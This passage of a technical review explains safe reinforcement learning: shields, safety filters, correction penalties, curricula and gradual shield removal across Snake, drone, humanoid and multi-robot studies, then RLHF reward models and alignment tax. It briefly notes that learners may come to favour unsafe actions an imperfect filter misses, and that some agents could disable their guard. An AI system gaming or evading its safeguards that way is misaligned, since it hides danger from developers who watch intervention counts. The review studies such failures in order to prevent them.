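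Agent 3's rewards encouraged more risk-taking. It earned 10 for an apple and 100 for any win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01.

| How Agent 3 trained | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
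| Ordinary shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four policies performed about equally well. Chance would move each win count by about 9 games, so the gap between 906 and 925 is weak evidence of a real difference. With the shield off, the policy trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the policy trained without one. Training with the strict informed shield recovered 78 of those games. Each row covers only one policy, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gaps, but Agent 2 showed the same pattern on another map.

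In the table, the policy that had never trained with a shield won 913 games as soon as it got one. So in this game the shield helped mainly during play, and training with it added little or nothing. A developer whose simulator allows unlimited crashes would do best to train this agent without the shield and add it afterwards. That approach wouldn't suit a physical robot, and it might not work in the MiniGrid world with the adversary, where the unshielded agent hardly learned the task.

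### Why penalties for blocked actions taught so little

An ordinary shield unsurprisingly taught the snake little about danger, since the learner never saw what the blocked actions would have led to. The result for the informed shields is harder to explain, because they penalised every blocked choice as heavily as a defeat. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It applies to a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded learner loses reward when the collision happens. The early penalty may be harder for the learner to connect with the cause of the danger.

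The size of the penalty may also mislead the learner. Without a shield, a learner that chooses a corridor with a 2% risk of collision loses 100 points in about one game in fifty, or 2 points on average. The strict informed shield subtracts 100 points every time, the same as for a corridor where a collision is almost certain, so the learner can't tell a small risk from a large one. The permissive shield has a different weakness, because it penalises only choices after which even perfect play probably couldn't avoid a collision.

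The shield may also have encouraged a riskier style of play. All three versions of Agent 3 that trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off their opponent instead of eating apples and keeping their distance. Cutting off an opponent means getting close to it, which is much less dangerous while a shield blocks the worst moves. These policies had also spent little time in positions that follow a serious mistake, so they had little practice recovering from one. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

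Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with a shield also needs one in use.

### A proof that a filter need not reduce performance

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that training with a suitable safety filter does not lower the performance that a safe system can eventually reach. They call this a separation of safety and performance, because the filter can ensure safety by itself while the learner pursues only reward.

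Oh and colleagues start with a set of failure states, *F*, such as every state in which a car has hit a wall. A car travelling at full speed one metre from the wall hasn't failed yet, but no command can stop it from hitting the wall. They therefore define a smaller safe set, Ω\*, which contains every state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state *s* if every state it could lead to is in Ω\*, and *A*_safe(*s*) is the set of these actions.

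A filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It is perfect if it meets two conditions in every state in Ω\*:

- φ(*s*, *a*) is in *A*_safe(*s*) for every proposed action *a*.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already in *A*_safe(*s*).

So the filter stops everything unsafe and leaves everything else alone. The filtered decision process is the environment as the learner experiences it through this filter. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

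P_φ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = P(*s*′ | *s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) and *r*_φ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)).

The learner stores the proposed action, as in the first record of the water-tank table.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts in Ω\*. Rewards must be bounded, and the environment, the rewards and the filter must stay the same over time. (There are also some technical conditions on the sets of states and actions.) A fixed filter excludes a learner that can disable its guard, as some of the agents in the previous section did. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

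1. The guarded system never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then that policy running through the same filter comes within ε of the best policy that never risks failure.

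The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, which is also how Alshiekh and colleagues argued that learning converges with a shield. The third depends on comparing two equations for the best achievable value of a state. In the filtered process, the learner may propose anything:

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }.

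A planner that knew the safety rules would choose only among safe actions:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* in *A*_safe(*s*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }.

A perfect filter returns only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the actions in *A*_safe(*s*). Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. Applying either equation shrinks the difference between any two estimates by the factor γ, so each equation has only one solution, and the two solutions must be the same.

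Suppose a car approaching a corner can brake, turn or accelerate. Braking is worth 3, turning is worth 5, and accelerating causes a crash. The filter replaces accelerating with turning, so the learner finds that the three commands are worth 3, 5 and 5. The highest value, 5, is also the best a safe driver could achieve.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it circles as fast as possible along a line inside a wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered learners. For soft actor-critic (SAC), the only safety rule was that a violation ended the episode. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) was designed to keep violations within a budget.

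The more reliable filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in any of the five runs of each task. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered learner committed. On the goal task, both filtered learners earned about as much reward as SAC, and CPO caught up only with much longer training. On the circling task, the learner with the more reliable filter improved fastest and earned the most reward.

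The theorem doesn't account for that last gain, because it describes the result of enough training, not how quickly the learner gets there. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall often led the unfiltered learner into failure, while the filtered learner could spend that time on useful driving. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy. Much of the learning about safety happened earlier, when the researchers trained a separate policy to keep the car safe. That took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the driving policy.

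### How the two results fit together

With the shield on, all four versions of Agent 3 won at about the same rate in Snake, which is roughly what we would expect from the theorem. The Snake shield isn't a perfect filter, since it looks only 15 steps ahead and tolerates some risk. The theorem doesn't cover policies run without the shield, the setting in which shielded training did much worse in Snake.

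In the example of the car at the corner, turning and accelerating are equally good in the filtered process, so a policy that always accelerates is optimal there. That policy takes the corner perfectly with the filter on but crashes every time without it. The reward doesn't favour a policy that would also be safe without the filter, so chance differences in initialisation and exploration may decide which policy the learner ends up with.

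*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* shows how that tie can leave a learner stuck on an unsafe command. For a single state of a quadrotor, it trained a critic to predict the value of each command with the filter in place, then took 50 steps to try to improve a command. Commands that the filter corrected to the same safe command had the same value, so the critic gave no signal to move towards the safe set. The command stayed unsafe, and even the filter's corrected version of it wasn't the best safe command. This is consistent with the theorem, whose third claim applies only once the learner has come close to the best value. In the fuller experiments, learners usually trained without this problem when the filter was part of the environment, possibly because an imperfect critic still has some gradient to follow.

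Developers can break the tie by adding a penalty scaled to the size of each correction, or by gradually removing the guard so that the policy has to take over. Both methods change the training problem to which the theorem applies.

### Filters that block too much or too little

Perfect filters are rare. A filter with a formal guarantee must prove that an action is safe before allowing it, and it may fail to find a proof for a safe action. As Krasowski and colleagues put it, the provably safe actions are a subset of the safe ones. If the filter in the corner example couldn't verify the turn and always substituted braking, the system would still be safe, but the best available value would fall from 5 to 3, and further training could not recover the difference.

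A stricter shield can still improve how the policy behaves without a shield if the learner receives penalties. In Snake, Agent 2 earned slightly less reward during training with the strict informed shield than with the permissive one, but the resulting policy collided less often when run without a shield. The best threshold therefore depends partly on whether the policy will always run with a shield.

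*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a post-posed shield usually intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and that this late intervention may force the agent into safe but inefficient behaviour. That paper adds shields only at deployment, whereas the theorem covers a policy that trained with its filter. Such a policy can learn, for example, to approach a corner in a way that avoids a sudden correction.

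Filters that miss some unsafe actions cause a different problem. In the Safety Gymnasium tests, a violation ended the episode and with it all future reward, so the learner had good reason to avoid unsafe actions that the imperfect filter missed. If a violation saves time and doesn't reduce reward, training will favour those actions. The filter then intervenes less often as the system becomes more dangerous, and a developer who watches only the number of interventions will mistake this for progress.

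Better filters are hard to compute. Oh and colleagues say the exact method for their kind of filter becomes impractical beyond six continuous dimensions. Their car's observations had at least 40, so they used neural approximations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the model from experience and updates the shield as data arrive. The learner then has to explore both within and beyond what the current shield allows, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration. If the shield has wrongly blocked a safe action, the mistake can't appear in the data until someone or something tries that action.

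## Tuning the guard to teach: penalties, resets and gradual withdrawal

A correction penalty breaks the tie between an unsafe command and the safe one that the filter substitutes for it. In their drone study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used the penalised reward

*r*′ = *r* − α ‖*u*_proposed − *u*_certified‖².

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *u*_proposed is the policy's command (four rotor thrusts), and *u*_certified is the command the filter sends to the drone. The double bars stand for the distance between the two commands, which is zero if the filter changes nothing.

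The developer chooses the weight α. The penalty for a correction of size 0.1 is 0.01 at α = 1, 0.1 at α = 10 and 1 at α = 100, while the drone's reward for following its path is at most 1 per step. Doubling a correction quadruples the penalty because the formula squares the distance. The penalty therefore differentiates slightly unsafe commands from very unsafe ones, which the flat penalties in Snake do not.

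In theory, any penalty weight α above zero should be enough to ensure that the best policy never triggers the filter. The filter replaces unsafe proposals, so the policy gains nothing from making one and incurs the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument, but they warn that in practice the weight affects what the policy learns, and that a trained policy may still propose unsafe commands.

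### The drone study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. The drone had five seconds, with 50 commands a second, so a perfect flight would earn a return of 250. The predictive filter looked 20 steps ahead. The researchers trained each version of the policy five times with different random seeds and tested it from 100 safe starting states. They left the penalties out of the returns they reported.

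They made three changes to ordinary training:

- **Filtering:** the filter corrects commands during training as well as in the final tests.
- **Correction penalty:** the learner receives *r*′ instead of *r*.
- **Safe reset:** each episode starts from a state where the filter can find a safe route. A drone can be inside its limits and still be certain to break them, for example if it is flying outwards at full speed beside the boundary. The program discards such starting states and draws new ones.

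They then trained a policy with every combination of the three. Filtering brought violations during training close to zero, especially when combined with safe resets. The penalty reduced violations, raised the return and made the drone's commands smoother. Safe resets sped up learning considerably and raised the final return. Using all three gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations during training.

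The policies trained with filtering and safe resets reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the standard policy, and needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. But the filter's calculations made each step about five times slower, so reaching 200 would have taken roughly twice as long in real time. The saving in steps matters more on a physical drone, where every training step uses flight time.

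The next experiment varied α with all three changes in place. The standard policies used for comparison were trained without the filter, with either no penalty or a flat penalty for each step outside the limits. The table includes the flat penalty that worked best, 0.1.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
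| Standard, flat penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The best weight α depends on whether the filter will stay on. Setting α = 1 gives the highest return with the filter on, but the policy is almost useless without it, as its return falls from 214.1 to 31.2. Raising α to 10 lowers the return with the filter on by 3.4 points, but the resulting policy follows the path about equally well with or without the filter.

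At α = 10, returns varied much more without the filter (standard deviation 50.0) than with it (14.0), so some flights without it must have gone badly. At α = 100, the standard deviation without the filter was only 19.1. If there is a real chance that the filter will fail, the heavier penalty may be worth its lower average return.

The path itself goes outside the limits, so a drone can earn a good return without the filter and still be unsafe. The standard policies had the highest returns without the filter partly because nothing stopped them from following the path outside the limits. Larger weights led to fewer violations with the filter off, but even α = 100 didn't eliminate them.

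The experiments don't show why the small weights worked so badly when in theory any positive weight should be enough. One likely reason is that training stops well before it finds the best policy, and a tiny penalty is hard to detect among much larger changes in the tracking reward. The lower return at α = 100 could come from exploration. PPO tries random variations on its preferred command, and many of these need correcting near a limit, so a heavy penalty pushes the policy away from the limit and therefore from the path.

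Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested their policies on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, after training them in a simulator that copied its software. The drone had 15 seconds to fly two laps, for a maximum return of 375. Each policy flew five times with the filter on. The standard policy trained without a penalty averaged 263.5, and the policy trained with all three changes at α = 1 averaged 316.1, a gain of 20%. But a standard policy trained with a flat penalty of 1 for breaking the limits averaged 311.7, so most of the gain was possible without filtering during training. The three changes improved safety during training more clearly. At α = 1, 6.3% of training steps were outside the limits, compared with 14.3% for the flat penalty and 47.7% for no penalty.

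The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the real drone. Its model of the drone was wrong by as much as 0.1267, but the filter allowed for errors of only 0.0515 because the researchers treated the largest errors as outliers. The study gives no results for real flights with the filter off.

### Penalties for a policy that will run alone

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports a similar trade-off on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Larger penalties for interventions helped the policy learn to be safe sooner and made the final policy safer, but lowered its return. Any penalty above zero was enough when the guard used a predictive model to decide when to intervene, but the penalty had to be fairly large when the guard used simpler rules of thumb.

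In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) planned from the start to remove the filter after training. Their humanoid robots have little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of where they are, so a filter is hard to run reliably on the robot.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe. It can simply be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter requires that

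rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*,

where *k* is a constant, so the robot has to slow down as it gets closer. With *k* = 1 per second, it may approach an obstacle at 2 metres a second from 2 metres away, but only at half a metre a second from half a metre away. The penalty has two parts. The first measures how far the proposed command breaks this rule. The second grows with the size of the correction but levels off, so that a very large correction can't make it overwhelm the reward for the task.

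Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a policy to cross a flat area with obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of tests in which the robot reached its goal.

| Trained with | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

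When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty fixed most of the problem, but the penalty alone did almost as well as the combination. The gap was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The filter made a clearer difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. The combination then succeeded in 91.7% of tests without a runtime filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

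Removing the filter raised even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues also took policies trained with both the filter and the penalty and ran them without the filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot steered around obstacles when its operator's commands would have sent it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without them stumbled. These demonstrations show that the method can work on hardware, but they don't give a failure rate.

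### Resets arranged as a curriculum

The drone's safe resets affected only where an episode began. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use resets in the middle of an episode and choose their order to help the learner. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult ready to catch them, and later with only knee and elbow pads. In their method, an automatic teacher applies the protections to the learner, its student. They assume the protections won't be available after training, so they aim for a policy that performs well without them.

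Each intervention is a pair (*D*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ). When the student enters a trigger state in the set *D*ᵢ, the teacher moves it to a safe state drawn from the reset distribution *T*ᵢ. A reset doesn't directly add to or subtract from the student's reward, but the student has a limit, τᵢ, on its expected number of visits to trigger states per episode. A second limit, κᵢ, applies to visits to unsafe states. The learning algorithm increases the penalty for resets or failures while the student is over the corresponding limit, so developers set a tolerance instead of a fixed weight like α.

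Turchetta and colleagues prove two propositions about safety. The first concerns the student after training. Let κ be the failure limit in the original environment. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ,

then every policy that stays within its limits during training also stays within κ without the teacher. Without help, the student can fail by passing through a state where the teacher used to rescue it, or by reaching an unsafe state that the teacher didn't cover. If a policy needs a reset in 3% of episodes and fails in another 1%, it can fail in at most 4% once the teacher is gone.

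The second proposition states that the student can never fail during training if two conditions hold. The trigger states must include every unsafe state, and no single step may lead from outside the trigger region to an unsafe state.

The first proposition covers only policies that meet their limits, and a student may finish training without finding one. The second also depends on a reset that always works, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

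The teacher decides which intervention to use first and when to switch. It switches when the student's return is above one threshold and its rate of constraint violations is below another. To find a good order and good thresholds, the teacher trains a student and measures its final performance without help. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose new settings based on the results so far, and starts again with a new student.

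The first test was Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid where the student has to reach a goal without falling into the water. The student slips sideways on 20% of its moves. Two soft resets return the student to its previous position when it comes within one or two squares of the water. A hard reset sends it back to the start when it comes within one square. Turchetta and colleagues measured success in the original environment, with no teacher.

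| Training | Success without teacher | Failures per student during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised sequence | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at one square | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at two squares | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |

Students trained with only the hard reset didn't explore far enough to find the goal. A soft reset let them find it, but they then stopped improving because they lost only a step for a mistake that would end a real episode. The optimised sequence started with a soft reset and switched to the hard one later, when students already knew where the goal was and had to learn to be careful.

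In Frozen Lake, training with a guard produced a better bare policy than training without one. But to find the sequence, the teacher trained 30 students for 110,000 steps each, or 3.3 million steps in total, before the students in the table began. This search makes sense mainly if developers will train many students or can reuse the sequence.

The second test, Lunar Lander, was a landing task with rough ground around a flat pad. A narrow funnel kept the spacecraft close to the air above the pad, and a wide funnel gave it more freedom. The optimised sequence started with the narrow funnel and then switched to the wide one. Students trained with this sequence landed successfully 89.2% of the time without a teacher, about the same as the 88.5% for students that never had one. But they failed 1.7 times each during training, compared with 1,251 times for students that never had a teacher. Students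 trained with only the narrow funnel landed successfully 72.7% of the time, and those trained with only the wide one succeeded 79.2% of the time.

The optimised curriculum made training much safer, but the finished policies performed about as well on their own as ordinarily trained ones and were not clearly safer. In one set of runs, students trained with the curriculum failed in 10.5% of test landings, compared with 7.9% for students without a teacher. When Turchetta and colleagues reused the curriculum on students with noisy sensors, 83.4% of landings succeeded, compared with 86.0% without a teacher. For students with a smaller network, 92.1% succeeded with the curriculum and 94.5% without a teacher.

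### Relaxing protection over time

A developer can also start with a strict safety limit and relax it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, call the safety budget "another tuning dial". The budget is the total safety cost that a policy may build up in an episode, for instance by spending time in a hazardous area. On their harder tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

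They also gave the policy its remaining budget as an input. A robot halfway through a hazardous area may have enough budget left to take the short way out, or so little that only the longer way is safe, and its position alone doesn't determine which.

Gradually raising the budget reduced violations while a simulated pendulum learned to swing upright. On harder tasks, it generally lowered the safety cost during training, with returns close to those of the strongest comparison method. But there was still a burst of violations at the start, because the budget only affects what the learner aims for and doesn't block any actions.

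A shield can prevent that first burst. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a shield in six small grid worlds, then removed the shield. The agents could see only part of their surroundings, so the shield tracked every situation an agent might be in and blocked actions that could lead to a failure or a dead end. This required information about which moves were possible, but not how likely they were.

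Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes and, after the first 1,000, switched off the shield in one of two ways. Some agents lost it all at once. For others, the shield applied with a probability *p*, which fell gradually from 1 to 0. Whenever it didn't apply, the agent could take an unsafe action and lose reward for it. The table shows violations over the 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds, with at most one per episode.

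| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed gradually earned about as much reward as those that kept it. Agents whose shield was removed suddenly earned less, but still more than agents that never had one. The low count during gradual removal partly reflects episodes in which the shield was still active, so the figures after learning, which favour gradual removal by a factor of 100, give a fairer comparison.

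### Why removal worked here and failed in Snake

In Snake, policies that trained with a shield did worse without it than a policy that never had one. One reason this differs from Carr and colleagues' results is that rewards were harder to find in their worlds. In one, an agent moving at random without a shield reached the goal about 1% of the time. In another, it crashed after about 12 steps on average, whereas a shielded agent moving at random survived and reached the exit after about 47. Unshielded agents therefore had few rewards to learn from, while shielded agents could discover the goal and still use that knowledge after the shield was removed. The unshielded Snake agent had no such difficulty finding rewards, so it was a much stronger competitor.

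The grid-world agents also kept learning after the shield was removed, whereas the Snake experiments tested policies without further training. After sudden removal, agents could still learn about danger by running into it, as the 1,867 violations suggest. Gradual removal let them occasionally experience danger while the shield still prevented most accidents.

In the removal experiments, Carr and colleagues stopped the shield from blocking actions but left part of its knowledge in place. The agent's input still included the list of situations it might be in, calculated from the same partial model that the shield used. They note that an agent trained with this input can't run without it.

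Measuring return alone can also miss safety violations. Agents whose shield was removed suddenly earned higher returns than agents that never had one, but they still had 502 violations after learning. The drone results show the same problem at α = 10, where the return stayed at 210.7 although the policy broke its limits.

Gradually removing a shield still requires some failures during training. Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. The worlds they describe are also small, with a few hundred to a few thousand states. A robot in a city could get into far more dangerous situations, and would probably encounter only a small fraction of them while its shield was being phased out.

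### Copying the filter into the policy

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a way to teach a policy about danger without exposing it to any. They work with teams of robots that share a space. A central filter needs every robot's position and proposed command, and the number of possible collisions it must check grows with the square of the team's size. For 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds.

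Simply removing the filter after training left the policies unsafe. With three robots and four obstacles, policies trained behind the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC) reached every goal, but 98.3% of test episodes included a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the learner overvaluing unsafe commands that the filter corrected and having almost no data on near-collisions.

To address the first cause, they replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the safe commands the robots actually carried out. Collisions fell to 8.0% of episodes. But when they used the same policy for a team of 16 robots, every episode had a collision, because the training data contained no crowds.

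To address the second cause, they generated artificial situations in which robots were close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving towards them, so no robot had to enter these situations. They calculated what the filter would do in each one and trained the policy to copy it. Training one system to imitate another in this way is called distillation. With both changes, the three-robot team had no collisions, and the 16-robot team had collisions in 7.0% of episodes.

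Across six combinations of robots, obstacles and types of movement, policies that sensed only their nearby surroundings had no collisions during training or in 1,800 episodes run without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights with real Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact.

In the hardest setting, the safe policies reached 93.4% of goals, compared with 99.9% for implicit Q-learning alone, because robots sometimes waited instead of going through a narrow gap. Giving more weight to reward and less to copying the filter raised this to as much as 97.9% without causing collisions among three robots, but it caused more collisions in teams of 16. As with α, the value that looks best under the training conditions can be less safe outside them.

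Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the penalty from *CBF-RL*. It worked about as well as their own method for a single robot in the simpler of their two types of movement. With several robots that had momentum, between 23% and 67% of episodes had collisions, and with four obstacles the robots reached few of their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages a robot from approaching anything, which it has to do to get through a crowd. They combined the penalty with SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO, so the original method might do somewhat better.

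The distillation method comes with a bound for robots that can change velocity instantly. Suppose a policy breaks the filter's speed rule, but never by more than ν. As a robot moves into the safety margin around an obstacle, *h* becomes negative and the rule requires it to back away, faster the deeper it goes. Once the required speed exceeds ν, the policy must retreat despite its error. So *h* never falls below −ν/*k*, and the robot can't collide if the margin is wider than ν/*k*. With *k* = 2 per second and a margin of 10 centimetres, the policy can break the rule by just under 20 centimetres a second indefinitely without a collision.

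This explains why an imperfect copy of the filter can be good enough. But training measures only the average error, and only in situations the developers generated. To turn that average into a bound on the probability of a collision, Gadipudi and colleagues have to assume that those situations cover the ones the robots will meet. For robots with momentum, the bound has an extra error term that can use up most of the margin, so the evidence that those robots are safe comes from tests.

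### Designs that keep the filter

Other recent work trains the policy to rely on its filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and trains the filter separately, so the policy never has to trade safety against return. Separating the two follows the same idea as the separation theorem of Oh and colleagues. It makes sense if the filter is always present and works well, but the filter in *FAITH* is a learned approximation, and by the paper's own account its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the deployed controller.

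In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at the start of training and much less later, as the policy's steering became smoother. That is encouraging, but a correction penalty makes such a decline harder to interpret, because the policy can also avoid the penalty by taking unsafe actions that the filter misses.

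## Human preference feedback as safety training and skill training

A developer who adds a correction penalty to a drone's reward explicitly sets the weight on safety, α. Ordinary RLHF has no such explicit weight, because raters judge whole answers and their views of harm and usefulness go into the same score. The weight on safety then depends on how developers instruct the raters and which questions they include in the data.

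### From comparisons to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked four to nine answers from best to worst.

The reward model learns to give each answer a number, *r*, so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people will choose:

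P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training reduces the average loss over all pairs, where

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer).

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B. The loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, the update raises B's score and lowers A's.

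The formula includes the labeller's choice but not the reason for it. A labeller might reject one answer because it explains how to break into a neighbour's house and another because it gets a date wrong. The reward model may learn from the text that these are different faults, but it has to score both on the same scale. A harmless but dull answer and an excellent one with a dangerous paragraph could therefore both score 1.

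Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. They acknowledged the mismatch and explained that training a model to put harmlessness first would require difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

### Training against the score

In the last stage, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only for the kind of text its labellers saw, so the full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

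total reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_start(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and the fraction compares how likely the trained model and the starting model are to give that answer. The logarithm, averaged over the trained model's answers, is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 200-token answer becomes twice as likely as before, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 200 × 0.69, or about 139. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty about 2.8, enough to cancel a strong preference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.14, and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

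The penalty limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model, but it isn't a safety rule. If the starting model answers dangerous questions, the penalty slows the model's learning to refuse them, just as it would slow its learning of a bad habit.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests. The table gives results for the versions with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), tested with a few worked examples in each prompt.

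| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues first tried to repair the losses with a stronger drift penalty. On a small model, even 100 times the usual β didn't fully restore the reading scores, and it made the model much worse at what labellers wanted. They had more success adding a second objective,

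γ E[log π(text from GPT-3's original training data)],

which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text. With γ at 27.8, most of the lost ability came back and labellers liked the answers about as much as before.

The score on DROP without worked examples fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding pretraining text to the training raised it only to 15.2. A model trained only to imitate written answers scored 15.8, so the human preference comparisons were probably not the main cause of the loss.

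These figures are also weak evidence of how much training for harmlessness reduces capability. The people labelling the training data put helpfulness first, so the model lost reading ability while learning mainly to be helpful. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, but safety judgements can't have caused much of it.

### A bonus for large models

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In one task, workers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers then usually trained a single reward model on both sets of judgements.

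Bai and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF made the small models worse. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and performed about the same as before when it included some. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" and concluded that RLHF doesn't compromise the abilities of large models.

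The comparison between model sizes calls for caution. Nearly all the labelled answers came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from feedback on text unlike their own. The tests also listed the possible answers in a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. And if the gain disappears once the prompt contains worked examples, RLHF may mostly have taught the model what a question was asking for, which it could also have learned from the examples.

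### Helpfulness against harmlessness

When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons, it did much worse than chance on the other kind. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a much lower score means the model learned a preference that is often wrong for the other kind. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data, for example, has learned to score full answers highly, including full answers to requests for help with a crime.

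Mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness data fixed much of this problem, and larger reward models were less affected by it. Multiplying the weight on harmlessness by ten cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

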